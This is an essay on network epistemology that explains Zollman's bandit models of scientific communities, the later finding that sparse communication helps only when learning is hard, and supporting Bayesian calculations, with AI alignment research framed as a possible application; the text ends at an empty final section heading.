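# When sparse communication helps a scientific community, and whether AI alignment research is such a case

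## How the network model of a scientific community works

Network epistemology studies how the pattern of communication in a group affects what its members come to believe. Much of the field relies on agent-based models, which are computer simulations of how a group behaves when each member, or agent, follows simple, fixed rules. One family of these models represents scientists who choose between two rival methods and learn about a method only when somebody uses it. In some of these simulations, scientists who see fewer of their colleagues' results are more likely to eventually agree on the better method, but they take longer to do so.

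Alignment research aims to make AI systems, including very capable ones, reliably do what their developers and users intend. Researchers in the field pursue different agendas, each with its own methods and its own account of how it would make AI safer. Choosing an agenda might resemble the choice in the model, because a researcher cannot know beforehand which agenda is better and may learn how good one is mainly from the people who pursue it.

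### A choice between two drugs

A group of clinicians treats a disease with a drug that succeeds in half of all cases, a rate they know well from long experience. Then a company brings out a second drug for the same disease. It is either slightly better or slightly worse than the old one, and nobody knows which. Each clinician prescribes the drug she thinks better, keeps track of how her patients do, and hears from some of her colleagues how theirs did. If the results change her mind, she changes drugs. The example comes from Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*

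Statisticians call this kind of choice a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A gambler facing two machines with unknown payout rates can learn about a machine only by playing it, so testing the other machine means giving up a play on the one that looks best so far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) describes the same tension in research, where a scientist has to decide when to stop exploring alternatives and start exploiting the one that looks most suitable.

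*Learning from Neighbours*, by the economists Bala and Goyal (1998), analyzes what happens when many such gamblers can watch one another. One of its applications is to farmers deciding whether to plant a new crop. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, by the philosopher Kevin Zollman (2007), brought the model into the philosophy of science by applying it to scientists. Zollman simulated small communities, whereas Bala and Goyal had mostly proved theorems about infinite ones.

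In Zollman's version, a "success" can be any good outcome from applying a method or theory, not only a cured patient. Zollman compares the model to the philosopher Larry Laudan's view that scientists should choose the theory with the greatest expected ability to solve problems. An established theory's expected value is well known from its long record, while a new theory's is uncertain until someone tries it.

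### One round of the model

The old drug succeeds with probability 0.5. The new drug succeeds with probability 0.5 + g or 0.5 − g, where g is the payoff gap. The modeller sets the new drug's true rate to 0.5 + g, so the new drug is better. The clinicians know the old drug's rate and the two possible rates for the new one, but not which of the two is true.

Each clinician has a credence, which is the probability she gives to the new drug being better. The simulation draws the starting credences at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, so on average half the community starts out favouring the new drug. In each round, a clinician gives all n of her patients the new drug if her credence is above 0.5 and the old drug if it is below. She then updates her credence on her own results and those of her neighbours in the network, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising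 a probability in the light of evidence.

Suppose that g is 0.05, and that a clinician with a credence of 0.6 treats ten patients with the new drug and sees four successes. If the drug is the better one, with a success rate of 0.55, exactly four successes in ten have a probability of 0.1596. If it is the worse one, with a rate of 0.45, the probability is 0.2384. Bayes' rule weights each figure by the credence behind it:

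0.6 × 0.1596 / (0.6 × 0.1596 + 0.4 × 0.2384) ≈ 0.501

She stays with the new drug, but only just.

The arithmetic is simpler in odds. A credence of 0.6 is odds of 1.5 to 1 in favour of the new drug. Each success multiplies the odds by (0.5 + g)/(0.5 − g), which here is 11/9, and each failure divides them by the same number. Each success cancels one failure, so only the surplus of one over the other matters. Four successes and six failures are two more failures than successes, so the new odds are 1.5 × (9/11)², or about 1.004 to 1, which is nearly even.

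If one neighbour also reports four successes out of ten, failures outnumber successes by four in total, the odds fall to 0.67, and her credence drops to 0.40. She then prescribes the old drug in the next round. This doesn't take extraordinary bad luck, since a drug with a true success rate of 0.55 produces four or fewer successes in ten about 26% of the time.

The clinicians update on data as good Bayesians, but the model simplifies them in two ways. First, they care only about the expected payoff of the current round, so a clinician with a credence of 0.49 never tries the new drug just to learn more about it. Second, they update only on the results they see, not on their neighbours' choices. If a colleague keeps prescribing the new drug after a string of failures, a shrewder observer might suspect that the colleague has seen good results elsewhere, but the model's clinicians don't make this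 inference. Bala and Goyal (1996) explain in *Learning from Neighbors*, the working-paper version of their article, that they made both simplifications to keep the mathematics tractable and to isolate the effect of who observes whom.

### The point of no return

Patients who take the old drug have a 50% chance of recovering whether the new drug is better or worse. Their results are equally probable on both hypotheses, so Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 1 and no credence changes. According to Zollman, further work on the old treatment may refine its delivery or reduce its side effects, but researchers cannot learn from it whether the new treatment is better.

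So if every clinician's credence is below 0.5 at the same time, nobody tests the new drug. Without tests, no informative results can arrive, and the credences never change.

Zollman illustrates this with four medical researchers whose credences in a new treatment are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The two more optimistic ones test it. The treatment is in fact better, but both tests come out mildly discouraging. Each result has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. Because the treatment is better, the probability of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. All four see both results, and their credences fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46, so none will ever test the treatment again. Had the most optimistic researcher seen only her own result, her credence would have been about 0.56 and she would have run another round of tests.

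The community can make only one permanent mistake, which is to abandon a new drug that is better than the old one. If the new drug is worse, the clinicians who use it keep producing evidence against it and eventually give it up.

Any finite community can make that mistake. Bala and Goyal argue that some finite run of failures would make even the most optimistic agent switch, and that there is always a small chance that everyone gets such a run at once. They also prove that in a connected network, all agents end up with the same payoff in the long run. A network is connected if a chain of neighbours leads from any agent to any other. When one drug is better than the other, the community therefore cannot stay split between them indefinitely.

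Zollman points out that the trap depends on two assumptions. The first is that researchers gather evidence by acting on their beliefs. If information about the new treatment came from outside, it would keep arriving after they had given up on that treatment. The second is that work on one option yields no information about its rivals. If experiments with the old treatment also taught researchers something about the new one, a community that had gone back to the old treatment could still discover its error.

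In the 2007 version, a simulation ends either when everyone uses the old option or when every credence is above 0.9999, which makes a reversal so unlikely that Zollman ignores the possibility. The modeller repeats the simulation thousands of times with new starting credences and new random outcomes, and counts how often the community ends up with the better option.

### Who sees whose results

The modeller represents communication as a network, with a point for each agent and a line between any two who see each other's results. In the complete network, every agent has a line to every other, so ten agents need 45 lines. If all ten test the new drug, each one updates on ten batches of results per round.

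In the cycle, the agents form a ring and each has lines only to her two neighbours, so ten agents need ten lines. Each agent updates on at most three batches of results per round, her own and her neighbours'. Agents do not pass on what they have heard. Results from the far side of the ring can affect an agent only indirectly, by leading agents in between to take up or drop the new drug, which changes the results they produce.

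The wheel is a ring with a hub, one additional agent connected to everyone. It is a small version of what Bala and Goyal call the Royal Family, a handful of agents whom everyone observes. In their example, infinitely many agents stand in a line, and each observes her two neighbors and the same five royals.

Suppose g is 0.05, each agent runs one trial per round, and everyone starts with a credence of 0.55, so everyone tries the new drug. With probability 0.45⁵, or about 1.8%, all five royals fail in the first round. Every agent in the line then sees those five failures and at most three successes from her own neighbourhood, and the surplus of at least two failures lowers her credence to 0.45 or below. The whole infinite society abandons the better drug after one round, even though 55% of its trials succeeded. Bala and Goyal prove that without the royals, when agents are linked only to their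 neighbours, the society settles on the better drug with probability 1.

Zollman found a similar result in simulations of communities of a realistic size. The cycle was more reliable than the wheel, and the wheel was more reliable than the complete network. Rosenstock and colleagues called the difference in reliability between the cycle and the complete network the Zollman effect.

### The 2010 version

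The 2007 model assumes that scientists know the two possible success rates of a new method in advance. Zollman listed this among the model's less innocuous assumptions, and a second version, published in 2010, drops it. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018), which builds on the second version, describes each agent as having a beta distribution for each option, old and new, that represents her beliefs about every success rate from 0 to 1. The shape of this distribution depends on two numbers, α and β, which can be thought of as the successes and failures she has seen so far. Her best estimate of the success rate is α/(α + β), and she uses whichever option has the higher estimate.

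An agent updates by adding her successes to α and her failures to β. If she starts with α = 3 and β = 2, she estimates a success rate of 0.6. After four successes and six failures she has α = 7 and β = 8, and her estimate is 7/15, or about 0.47. The simulation draws the starting values at random between 0 and 4, as if the agents had seen very little evidence, so a single batch can overturn their initial opinions. Zollman stopped these runs after 10,000 rounds and looked at what the agents had learned.

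Abandoning the new drug is less final here, because agents also learn about the old drug when they try it. A bad enough run of results can push an agent's estimate for the old drug below its estimate for the new one, leading it to return to the new drug. But as data accumulate, the estimate for the old drug settles near its true value, and a community that has abandoned the new drug at an estimate of, say, 0.45 has little reason to try it again.

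### Three parameters

Apart from the shape of the network, three numbers define the problem that a community faces.

The payoff gap, g, determines how much a clinician can learn from a trial. In the 2007 version, when the new drug is better, each trial adds 2g surplus successes on average, and each surplus success raises the logarithm of the odds by about 4g. The average gain per trial is therefore about 8g², so halving the gap quadruples the number of trials needed. With a gap of 0.05, a clinician needs roughly 460 trials to move from even odds to a credence of 0.9999. With a gap of 0.001, the value that Rosenstock and colleagues report for both of Zollman's papers, the clinician needs more than a million. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a 2025 handbook chapter, Zollman makes the general point that a bandit problem is hard when the payoffs of the options are close together or vary a lot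 from one trial to the next.

The batch size, n, is the number of trials each agent runs before everyone updates and chooses again. A large batch averages out much of the luck. With a small batch, agents choose again while the evidence is still mostly noise, and in this model a decision to stop testing may be irreversible.

The community size, N, is the number of researchers who choose between the same options and learn from one another. In a complete network, a larger community gives everyone more data in each round, up to N × n trials, whereas in a cycle each researcher sees at most 3n trials however large the community is. A larger community is also more likely to include someone willing to try the new option. In the 2007 version, the chance that every researcher starts with a credence below 0.5 is one in 2 to the power N, which is about 6% for four researchers and 0.1% for ten. In that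 case nobody tries the new option, even though it is better, and no pattern of communication can help.

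## The case that sparse communication prevents early agreement on a wrong answer

If every scientist works on whatever looks best and everyone sees the same evidence, a few discouraging results can make them all drop an idea at once. The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens thought that rewards could prevent this. A scientist may pursue an approach she thinks is probably wrong if she would get most of the credit for its success. Zollman proposed a remedy that lets each scientist work on the approach she thinks best. Scientists who see different parts of the evidence will disagree for a while, so the community keeps testing more than one approach.

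### What the simulations found

Zollman's 2007 simulations covered communities of 3 to 10 researchers, with a payoff gap of 0.001 and 1,000 trials per researcher in each round. At these settings, ten researchers agree on the better option in about 89% of runs if each sees the results of all nine colleagues (a complete network), and in about 97% if each sees the results of only two (a cycle). The sparser network therefore reduces the rate of permanent error from about 11% to about 3%.

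Zollman also simulated every possible network of three to six researchers, 10,000 times each. Among the six-person networks, the best single predictor of success was density, the share of possible lines that are present. Denser networks did worse. Clustering, the degree to which a researcher's neighbours are also each other's neighbours, lowered reliability a little further. How unequally the lines were distributed made no difference, which suggests that the wheel does worse than the cycle because it has more lines, not because one member is prominent.

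In four of the five most reliable networks, removing any single line would have split the community in two. The five fastest networks were complete or missing at most three lines. A slightly more reliable network sometimes took much longer to reach agreement.

### From an unlucky batch to a lost option

With a gap of 0.001, one researcher's batch carries very little information. A thousand trials of the better option produce 501 successes on average, but the number typically varies by about 16 in either direction. About 46% of batches contain fewer than 500 successes and so count against the better option.

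Suppose six researchers, A to F, sit in a ring in alphabetical order. Only A and D have credences above 0.5, so only they test the new option. A has bad luck and gets 470 successes in 1,000 trials, while D gets 505. The table gives everyone's credence before and after this round.

| Researcher | Before | After, in a complete network | After, in a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
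| B | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| D | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| E | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| F | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

In the complete network, all six update on 975 successes in 2,000 trials. D's own results were mildly encouraging, but A's outweigh them, so D's credence falls below 0.5 along with everyone else's, and nobody tests the new option again.

In the cycle, A's results reach only B and F. A stops testing, but D hasn't seen the bad batch and keeps testing. If D's next batch contains 515 successes, E's credence rises to 0.51 and E starts testing too. E's results reach F, who never sees D's, and F may eventually persuade A to test again. The unlucky batch misleads A in both networks, but in the cycle someone is still collecting data that could correct the mistake.

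Zollman calls this resistance to sudden change "inertia" and measured it by comparing the complete six-person network with the most reliable one. After disappointing results, four times as many researchers switched options in the complete network. When only one researcher was still testing the new option, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody testing it in the next round. These figures come from only 100 runs, but they fit the explanation. Sparse networks limit the spread of good results as well as bad ones, which is why they are slow.

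### Why ten researchers who share everything fail one time in nine

For the complete network, a short calculation gives nearly the same failure rate as the simulation. Everyone sees the same results, so Bayes' rule multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, and the researcher who starts out most optimistic stays that way. The community stops testing when her credence falls below 0.5.

Let c be her starting credence, so that her odds against the new option are (1 − c)/c. Each success multiplies those odds by 0.499/0.501, and each failure multiplies them by 0.501/0.499. Because the new option really succeeds with probability 0.501, the average multiplier per trial is

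0.501 × (0.499/0.501) + 0.499 × (0.501/0.499) = 0.499 + 0.501 = 1

The odds against the new option, averaged over many runs, therefore stay at (1 − c)/c however long the runs last. In each run, the community either reaches the right answer, with the odds against almost 0, or gives up on the new option when those odds reach about 1. The average can stay at (1 − c)/c only if that fraction of the runs ends in failure.

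The most optimistic of ten researchers starts with an average credence of about 0.91, which would mean a failure rate of 10%. Averaging over all possible starting credences gives 11%, a slight overestimate because the last batch usually moves the odds a little past 1.

Suppose instead that the ten researchers never communicate. By the same reasoning, each ends up with the old option about 69% of the time, including the 50% of cases in which she favours it from the start. Because their results are independent, all ten end up with it only about 2.6% of the time (0.693 to the tenth power). In the other 97% of cases, at least one researcher holds on to the better option. But the others never hear about it, and on average seven of the ten stay with the worse option permanently.

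The cycle's failure rate, about 3%, is close to the chance that ten isolated researchers all fail. In a cycle, as in isolation, one researcher's chance results have little effect on distant researchers. But a researcher who has kept to the right answer can still convince her neighbours, who can then convince theirs.

### Stubborn researchers

The 2010 model, in which researchers estimate the success rates of both options from scratch, produced the same ranking of the three networks. Zollman also used it to test a second way to keep the community from abandoning an option, which was to make the researchers harder to persuade.

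In that model, the larger a researcher's starting α and β, the more stubborn she is. A researcher who starts with α = 3 and β = 2 and one who starts with α = 3,000 and β = 2,000 both estimate a success rate of 0.6. If both then see 400 successes in 1,000 trials, the first researcher's estimate falls to 0.40 and the second's only to 0.57, because the second's starting values carry as much weight as 5,000 observed trials.

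Zollman drew the starting values from wider and wider ranges in communities of seven. When the range went up to 1,000, the cycle was still the most reliable network. When it went up to around 3,000, the three networks were almost equally reliable, each slightly worse than a cycle of open-minded researchers. Well above that, the order reversed and the complete network did best. Researchers this stubborn don't abandon an option after a bad run, so sharing all results no longer does harm, and they need all the evidence they can get to change their minds.

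Communities did badly when their researchers were both hard to persuade and saw few results, because the researchers often still disagreed when the runs ended. These communities hadn't settled on the wrong answer, and some might have found the right one with more time. Zollman still counted them as failures, since 10,000 rounds of experiments is already far more than a real community could expect to run.

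Zollman concluded that a community should aim for transient diversity, a period in which it keeps testing several options before settling on one. Either sparse communication or stubbornness can produce such a period, but a community with too much of both may never settle.

### The peptic ulcer case

Zollman's historical example is the search for the cause of stomach ulcers. From the late nineteenth century, some doctors suspected bacteria and others blamed excess acid. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported that he had examined samples from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach. He had used a stain that shows the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* poorly. On the usual account, his study led researchers to abandon the bacterial hypothesis for some 20 years. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later showed that *H. pylori* causes most ulcers, and received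 the Nobel Prize for this work in 2005.

The example seems to fit the model closely. Palmer's study was large and looked careful, so researchers who read it reasonably turned to acid. Zollman suggested that if fewer people had read the study, or more of its readers had been stubborn, somebody might have kept looking for bacteria. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) retells the story the same way.

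This history is doubtful. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953, the decade before Palmer's study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 contained the word "acid" or a related term. Palmer's study could hardly have ended research on bacterial causes, since almost nobody was doing any. Many doctors at the time also thought that ulcers had several causes, including stress and personality, so they weren't choosing between only two explanations.

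A few decades earlier, researchers had blamed the wrong bacteria, others had failed to reproduce their findings, and interest had declined. That sounds like a community giving up after discouraging results, but Radomski and colleagues identify other reasons for the decline, including the success of an operation that reduced stomach acid. Nothing in their account suggests that doctors would have persisted if they had heard less from one another.

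They also object more generally that when more people read a flawed study, more people could notice the flaw. An earlier paper, which Palmer cited, had already pointed out the problem with his staining method. In Zollman's model, a wider audience adds no such scrutiny, because the agents' data are sometimes misleading by chance but never flawed.

Radomski and colleagues doubt that a better historical example will be easy to find. Such an example would need a community that pursued the superior theory and then dropped it, mainly because misleading results had spread widely. In their view, a stylised story can still show how such a failure could happen and suggest what to look for. It can't be evidence that dense communication has misled a real science. Without the ulcer case, the argument for sparse communication has to rest on the models and any support from experiments.

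### Searching among many solutions

A different kind of model gives the argument some independent support. In 2007 the political scientists David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated agents searching a very large number of possible solutions to a problem. Each solution is a string of choices, and how well one choice works depends on several of the others. An agent can therefore reach a local optimum, a solution that every small change makes worse even though a very different solution would be much better.

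In each round, an agent looks at her neighbours' solutions. If any work better than her own, she copies the best one; otherwise she tries a small change to her own. In a dense network, a good early solution spreads to everyone within a few rounds, and the whole group then searches for improvements to it. In a sparse network, separate parts of the group keep working on different solutions. According to Wu and O'Connor's summary of the findings, less connected groups tend to find better solutions but take longer. They add that James March showed in 1991 that groups whose members learn from one another too quickly can get stuck on an early solution.

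In the search model, an agent who tries a solution learns exactly how good it is, so bad luck never misleads anyone about the solutions that the group has tried. Copying can still hurt the group, because an agent who adopts her neighbour's solution gives up her own, which might have led to a better one after more work. Two very different mechanisms therefore favour sparse networks, so the result is less likely to be a quirk of bandit problems. But the search model supports only the broad idea that groups can agree too early, not the claim that scientists abandon good theories because of unlucky data.

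### How widely Zollman expected the result to hold

In a footnote to the 2007 paper, Zollman wrote that changing the payoff gap or the number of options would alter how often and how quickly the cycle, the wheel and the complete network succeeded, but not their ranking. The cycle would always be the most reliable and the complete network the fastest. He repeated the claim about the ranking in the 2010 paper. Rosenstock and colleagues later tested it over a much wider range of settings and found that the difference between the networks often disappears.

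Even in 2007, Zollman recommended more isolated researchers only where accuracy matters above all else, and better-connected ones where speed is important or where the community's initial estimates are probably close to the truth.

Zollman's 2025 handbook chapter makes a narrower claim. It presents diversity of search as the central finding of both bandit and landscape models but, citing Rosenstock and colleagues, says that the value of diversity "depends critically on the difficulty of the problem". People facing an easy problem will probably solve it whatever their network looks like. Sparse communication is one of several ways the chapter gives to keep a group exploring, along with strong initial opinions and even confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits what one already believes. Zollman warns that many of these methods have serious drawbacks, since they delay agreement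 and some tend to split a community into opposing camps. The chapter gives no general answer on whether more connections are good or bad for forming reliable beliefs.

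## The case that it helps only when learning is hard

The success rates Zollman reported in 2007 all came from one payoff gap, one batch size and communities of at most ten researchers. Rosenstock and colleagues kept the model's rules but varied these numbers. Over most of the range they tried, the cycle was slower than the complete network and no more reliable.

### A wider sweep of the same model

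In their main set of simulations, Rosenstock and colleagues varied the better option's success rate from 0.501 to 0.7 and kept the worse one's at 0.5. Batches ranged from 1 to 6,000 trials, with one comparison going up to 10,000, and communities had between 4 and 100 agents. They ran each setting at least 10,000 times, recording how often the community settled on the better option and how many rounds it needed. They compared only the cycle and the complete network, reasoning that if Zollman's result held anywhere, it should hold between those two.

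Small payoff gaps, small batches and large cycles all take a long time to simulate, so computing power limited which values they could test. The trends held for every value they tested. A smaller sweep of the 2010 version gave similar results.

The cycle's lead shrinks as the payoff gap grows. With ten agents and 1,000 trials per round, the lead is about 8 percentage points when the better option succeeds with probability 0.501, less than 2 points at 0.51, and zero from 0.525 upwards. Even when a treatment works 52.5% of the time instead of 50%, both networks find it almost every time.

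The cycle's lead was larger when each agent ran fewer trials per round, with the community again at ten agents and the better option's success rate at 0.51. An agent needs roughly the same total amount of evidence to make up her mind whatever the batch size, so the main effect of smaller batches is that she reconsiders more often. Suppose that agents in a cycle need 1,200 trials each. If everyone tests the new option in batches of 100, an agent sees 300 trials per round, counting her own and her two neighbors', and reaches 1,200 in 4 rounds. In batches of 20, she needs 20 rounds, and at the end of each she might give up because of a short run of bad luck.

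**Community size.** At Zollman's original gap and batch size, the cycle's lead over the complete network shrinks as the community grows beyond about ten. With 100 agents, the complete network finds the better option in 99.12% of runs and the cycle in 100%. The complete network takes 20 rounds on average and the cycle takes 1,977. Sparse communication therefore prevents fewer than one failure per hundred runs, but agreement takes about a hundred times as long.

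Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that the network matters only when learning is hard, which in this model means that the options are nearly equally good, each batch is small and the community is small. They also used the time communities took to agree as a rough measure of difficulty, and the settings with the longest times tended to have the largest Zollman effect.

They admit that it is odd for agents to benefit from seeing less data exactly when data are scarce. But scarce data make an early mistake likely, and without that risk a sparse network has nothing to prevent.

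Weatherall (2025), in *Introduction to Network Epistemology*, a lecture for newcomers to the field, gives the same three conditions and calls the effect outside them "very weak", which is a little more cautious than saying it vanishes. With 10,000 runs per setting, a difference of a tenth of a percentage point would be hard to tell from chance.

This caution also applies to Zollman's claim that the cycle does better than the complete network at every setting. Rosenstock and colleagues never found the complete network doing better. They acknowledge that the cycle may always have some advantage, even where it is too small for their simulations to detect. So Zollman may have been right that the cycle is always better, but at many settings the difference is too small to matter in practice.

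### How far one batch moves an opinion

Rosenstock and colleagues explain these patterns in words. The following original calculation uses the rules of the 2007 model to show how the three conditions fit together.

An agent's credence is easiest to work with as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of the new option. Log-odds are 0 at a credence of 0.5, about 2.3 at 0.91 and about 9.2 at 0.9999.

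Each trial of the better option raises the log-odds by about 8g² on average, so a batch of n trials raises them by about 8ng² on average. But the surplus of successes over failures varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about √n. Each surplus success adds about 4g to the log-odds, so the change in the log-odds has a standard deviation of about 4g√n. Dividing the average change by this standard deviation gives about 2g√n, which measures the information in a batch relative to luck.

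The table shows these quantities for batches of 1,000 trials. The last column gives the simulated Zollman effect for ten agents.

| Payoff gap (g) | Average change in log-odds | Standard deviation | Ratio | Batches with more failures than successes | Zollman effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 46% | about 8 points |
| 0.01 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.63 | 25% | under 2 points |
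| 0.025 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 5% | none detected |

At a gap of 0.001, a batch is almost pure noise, and an agent has to see hundreds of batches before their average is reliable. At 0.025, a typical batch raises an undecided agent's credence to about 0.99 in one round.

The gap and the batch size are one condition, because both the average and the standard deviation depend only on g²n. Making the gap ten times larger has the same effect as making the batch a hundred times larger. So the smallest batch in the comparison by Rosenstock and colleagues, ten trials at a success rate of 0.51, poses almost the same problem as Zollman's 1,000 trials at 0.501.

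So the payoff gap doesn't have to be tiny. With a gap of 0.05 and a single trial per round, the average change is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.2, close to the first row of the table. An agent in that position could learn the truth from a few hundred trials, but she is at risk because she reconsiders after every one. In a real field, then, the size of the difference between two approaches matters less by itself than how much evidence about it arrives before people next decide what to work on.

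Independent simulations support the arithmetic. *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023) reports simulations of the same model with 16 and 64 agents, including how many rounds the successful runs took. In a complete network of 16 agents with a gap of 0.001, increasing the batch from 16 trials to 64 cut the average from 5,121 rounds to 1,287, almost exactly a quarter. Keeping the batch at 16 and raising the gap to 0.01 cut it to 53, about a hundredth. A dependence on g²n predicts both results.

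The formula also accounts for the 20 rounds that 100 agents needed in the complete network. The most pessimistic of 100 agents starts with a credence of about 0.01, so her log-odds have to rise by about 13.8 to reach 0.9999. When all 100 agents test the new option, everyone's log-odds rise by about 0.8 per round, so this would take about 17 rounds. It takes slightly longer because only about half the agents test the new option at the start.

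In the cycle, an agent sees at most three batches per round, which together add 0.024. Even an agent who starts undecided needs about 380 rounds on average, and the run continues until the slowest of the 100 has finished. The delay can be much greater with smaller batches. With 64 agents, 64 trials per batch and a gap of 0.001, the runs for *Ignorance in Social Networks* took 419 rounds on average in the complete network and 109,127 in the cycle. A star, in which everyone is linked only to one central agent, has almost as many links as the cycle but took 68,818 rounds.

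### A ceiling on the failure rate

Theorists have proved for many kinds of bandit problem that learners who always choose the option that looks best can get stuck on the wrong one. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes a positive probability of failure as the typical case. That probability could be one in three or one in a billion, and *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) notes that a number of earlier proofs establish only that it is above zero. A short argument gives an actual figure for the 2007 model.

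The argument uses the odds *against* the new option. When the new option is better, each trial multiplies these odds by a factor that averages exactly 1, as the earlier calculation for ten researchers showed. The expected odds after the next trial therefore equal the current odds, whatever has happened so far. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. A gambler's money is a martingale if every bet is fair, because however much she has won or lost, her expected total after the next bet is what she has now.

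The average odds against the new option stay where they started, even though the log-odds in its favour rise on average in the table. In most runs, the odds against it shrink towards zero, but in a few they grow enough to keep the average unchanged.

In a complete network, the most optimistic agent is the last to give up on the new option. If her starting credence is c, her starting odds against it are (1 − c)/c. By the earlier calculation, this is also approximately the share of runs that fail. It is an upper limit on that share because her odds against the new option can be above 1 when a run fails.

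It remains to average over her starting credence. When N agents draw their credences uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance that all of them fall below c is c to the power N, so the highest has the probability density N × c^(N−1). The average of her starting odds against the new option is then

∫ N × c^(N−1) × (1 − c)/c dc = N × (1/(N − 1) − 1/N) = 1/(N − 1)

with the integral running from 0 to 1. A complete network of N agents therefore fails with probability at most 1/(N − 1).

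For ten agents, the ceiling is 0.111 and the simulated failure rate is about 0.11. For 100 agents, the ceiling is 0.0101, and Rosenstock and colleagues found a failure rate of 0.0088. In 10,000 runs, those rates correspond to 101 and 88 failures. Chance would typically move the count by nine or ten, so the two figures agree about as well as one could expect.

The ceiling doesn't depend on the payoff gap or the batch size. As long as each round moves opinions only a little, a complete network of ten fails about 11% of the time whether the gap is 0.001 or 0.0001, although the smaller gap makes the problem harder and requires a hundred times as many trials.

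Under these conditions, a community usually fails gradually. Suppose that five agents are testing the new option and the most optimistic agent has a credence of 0.91. At a gap of 0.001, she would stop testing after one round only if the group saw about 2,210 successes or fewer in 5,000 trials, when they should expect 2,505 with a standard deviation of 35. That practically never happens. Instead, the evidence turns slightly against the new option over dozens of rounds, and one agent after another stops testing. These runs look statistically just like runs in which the new option really is worse, so the agents could not tell from their shared data that they were making a mistake.

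### Why large steps make failure rarer

The failure rate gets close to the ceiling only if the odds against the new option are close to 1 when the last agent gives up. Small steps guarantee this because a small step can't carry the odds far past 1, but a large one can.

Suppose the most optimistic agent starts with odds of 0.1 against the new option. If every failed run ends with odds of almost exactly 1, a tenth of the runs must fail to keep the average at 0.1. If failed runs end with odds of 4 on average, only a fortieth can fail.

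Agents' beliefs move in larger steps when the gap between the options is larger. After a batch of 490 successes in 1,000 trials, agents who know that the gap is either +0.001 or −0.001 raise their odds against the new option by only 8%. If the gap is ±0.025, the same batch multiplies those odds by more than seven. But when the new option is better, a batch that bad or worse occurs about 25% of the time with the smaller gap and only about 1.4% of the time with the larger one. An unlucky batch does much more damage when the options are far apart, but its rarity more than makes up for that.

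The middle row of the table, with a gap of 0.01, lies between these cases. When five agents test the new option, there is about a 1.3% chance that their results are bad enough to make a colleague with a credence of 0.91 give up on it after one round. At this gap, a community can lose a good option through one unlucky round, but this is uncommon. The complete network's failure rate falls well below 11%, so the cycle has little room to improve on it.

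Pooling also makes the steps larger. When m agents test the new option and share everything, the standard deviation of a round's effect is √m times that of a single batch. This is part of why large communities do well, and it is the part Rosenstock and colleagues emphasise. They argue that agents in a large network get so much information each round that they are seldom misled.

Another reason large communities are safe in these simulations is that the modeller gives them a full range of starting opinions. The ceiling falls as N grows because a larger community is more likely to include someone who starts out very confident in the new option and keeps testing it through a long run of bad results. If no agent started with confidence above 0.6, the ceiling would be at least 0.4/0.6, or 67%, for a community of any size, and only pooled data would keep the failure rate down.

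### Why the cycle has no equally simple formula

The ceiling of 1/(N − 1) applies to every network, including the cycle. Whoever an agent's neighbours are, their tests leave her odds against the new option unchanged on average. If the community fails, every agent ends with odds of at least 1. So the failure rate in any network can't exceed the most optimistic agent's starting odds.

This helps explain why Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the effect reverse. When steps are small, the complete network already fails about as often as any network can, so a cycle can't do noticeably worse. The argument doesn't rule out a reversal when steps are large, but both networks then fail so rarely that a reversal would be hard to see.

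With ten agents at Zollman's settings, the cycle fails about 3% of the time, far below the ceiling. For the initially most optimistic agent's odds against the new option to average 0.111 across all runs, they must average nearly 4 at the end of failed runs, a credence of about 0.2. In a complete network, all testing stops as soon as she stops, which leaves her odds near 1. In a cycle, others may still be testing after she stops. Their results may persuade her to resume or lower her credence much further, and the community fails only when every agent has stopped testing.

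That is also why no similar formula gives the cycle's failure rate. In a complete network, one number, the total surplus of successes over failures, determines everyone's credence. In a cycle, each agent has seen a different set of results, so who gives up last depends on where the optimists are in the cycle and which batches near them went badly. Finding the failure rate therefore requires tracking all N credences at once, in practice by simulation.

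The chance that all N agents would fail if they worked alone, 0.693 to the power N, is a rough substitute that is already close for ten agents. For the complete network, the ceiling falls to (1 − 2^(1−N))/(N − 1) after allowing for runs that begin with every credence below 0.5 and so fail immediately, with odds already above 1. This correction makes a difference only in very small communities.

| Community size (N) | Ceiling for the complete network | All N fail when working alone | Difference |
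|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29.2% | 23.1% | 6.1 points |
| 6 | 19.4% | 11.1% | 8.3 points |
| 10 | 11.1% | 2.6% | 8.5 points |
| 20 | 5.3% | 0.07% | 5.2 points |
| 50 | 2.0% | almost 0 | 2.0 points |
| 100 | 1.0% | almost 0 | 1.0 points |

The difference is a crude estimate of the Zollman effect when steps are small. It comes close to the simulated values of about 8 points for ten agents and 0.88 points for 100, and it correctly rises up to about ten agents and then falls. It is less reliable for the smallest communities. With three agents, for example, the cycle and the complete network are identical, so the true effect is zero, but this method gives 4 points.

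The ceiling also limits how much sparse communication can help, because a network can't prevent more failures than would otherwise occur. With uniform starting credences, the Zollman effect is at most 5 points for 21 agents and 2 points for 51, whatever the batch size or the gap between the options. Only a different starting distribution of opinions, or a different kind of agent, could raise these limits.

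### What follows for real communities

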